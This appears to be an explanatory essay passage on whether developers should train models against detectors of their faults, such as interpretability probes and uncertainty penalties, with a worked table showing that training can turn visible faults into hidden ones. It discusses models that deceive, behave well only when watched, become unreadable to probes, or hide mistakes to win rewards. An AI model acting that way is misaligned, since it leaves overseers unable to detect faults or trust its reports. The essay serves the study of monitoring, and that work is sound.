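In 2026 researchers argued over whether developers should ever use a detector of a model's faults to train that model. Most of the debate concerns detectors that use a model's internal features to identify deception and similar misbehaviour, but the arguments apply equally to an uncertainty score.

Supporters of such training think that leaving a known fault in a model is itself a risk, and that training may remove the cause. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, argues this cautiously in *It is reasonable to research how to use model internals in training*. All training rewards some imperfect measure of what developers want, and Nanda sees no fundamental reason to allow measures of behaviour but forbid measures of internal features. Internal measures may even make some goals easier to specify. For example, they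 might help detect whether a model behaved well only because it knew someone was watching.

Nanda also argues that training usually produces whichever behavior is easiest to learn. A detector therefore has to be very robust if defeating it is the only way for a model to do its task well, but if the model also has an easy, honest way to score well, defeating the detector only has to be harder to learn than that. Results with uncertainty penalties are consistent with this. The penalty worked for MOPO's half-cheetah, which could jump well while staying near its data, whereas the delivery robot gets more reward in the waxed corridor than on any familiar route.

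Opponents reply that developers need at least one measure that they don't use in training. One commenter on Nanda's post points out that developers who train on a model's behaviour can still check its written reasoning, and after that its internal features. If they train on the internal features and the warning signs disappear, they have nothing left to check. The commenter also expects companies to adopt any useful technique until someone proves that it hides faults, which puts the burden of proof on the wrong side.

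A calculation from the same debate shows what is at stake. Suppose that, without training on the detector, 30% of training runs produce a good model, 60% a model with a fault that the detector reveals, and 10% a model with a fault that it misses. Training on the detector eliminates the visible faults, but it could do so in several ways:

| Effect of training on the detector | Good | Visible fault | Hidden fault |
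|---|---|---|---|
| No such training | 30% | 60% | 10% |
| Visible faults become hidden | 30% | 0% | 70% |
| Good and hidden both grow in proportion | 75% | 0% | 25% |
| The ratio of good to hidden triples | 90% | 0% | 10% |

Each side can point to the row where good and hidden models grow in proportion. The chance of a good model more than doubles, but so does the chance of a fault that the designers can't see. To keep hidden faults from becoming more common, training must multiply the ratio of good to hidden models by at least

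1 + (share with a visible fault)/(share of good models)

which here is 1 + 0.6/0.3 = 3. The more often a detector fires before training, the more the training has to achieve.

The detector gives the same clean result in each of the last three rows. A reserve detector that catches 80% of hidden faults would flag 56%, 20% or 8% of the models, so its flag rate would distinguish the outcomes. This is a strong argument for keeping one in reserve, whatever else developers train on. Its value again depends on how far the two detectors share errors, because a reserve with the same blind spots would flag almost nothing in any row.

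Nanda disputes what counts as a reserve more than the value of having one. "Model internals" covers many tools, and breaking one may leave others intact. If developers train against a frozen probe, they can probably fit a new one afterwards. Nanda worries more about regularly refitting the probe during training, because it puts pressure on the model to become unreadable to any probe. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* reports that a new probe still worked, which supports the expectation about frozen probes. Nanda also doubts that internal measures are reliable enough yet to serve as a final test. If they aren't, training on them would sacrifice less.

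Developers can also act on a detected fault without putting the detector in the reward. MacDermott wrote *validating against a misalignment detector is very different* partly to reject the idea that developers must either stop development or train against the detector. The reply, *when is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, recommends using good tests on throwaway runs to learn which training methods produce faults. It also warns that training on a badly chosen test can make good models rarer. If developers reward models for confessing few mistakes, for instance, one that never admits any has an advantage over an honest one. Penalising calls for help could favour overconfident policies in the same way.

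For the delivery robot, acting on the cause would mean using each handoff in the new corridor to collect data. Engineers could record the operator's trips, refit the learned model and retrain the policy on the plain reward. If the corridor is safe, the handoffs there stop because the estimator now has data from it. The waxed floor triggers no handoffs, so the engineers would learn about it only from an accident, a random check or a reserve estimator that can detect the slip.
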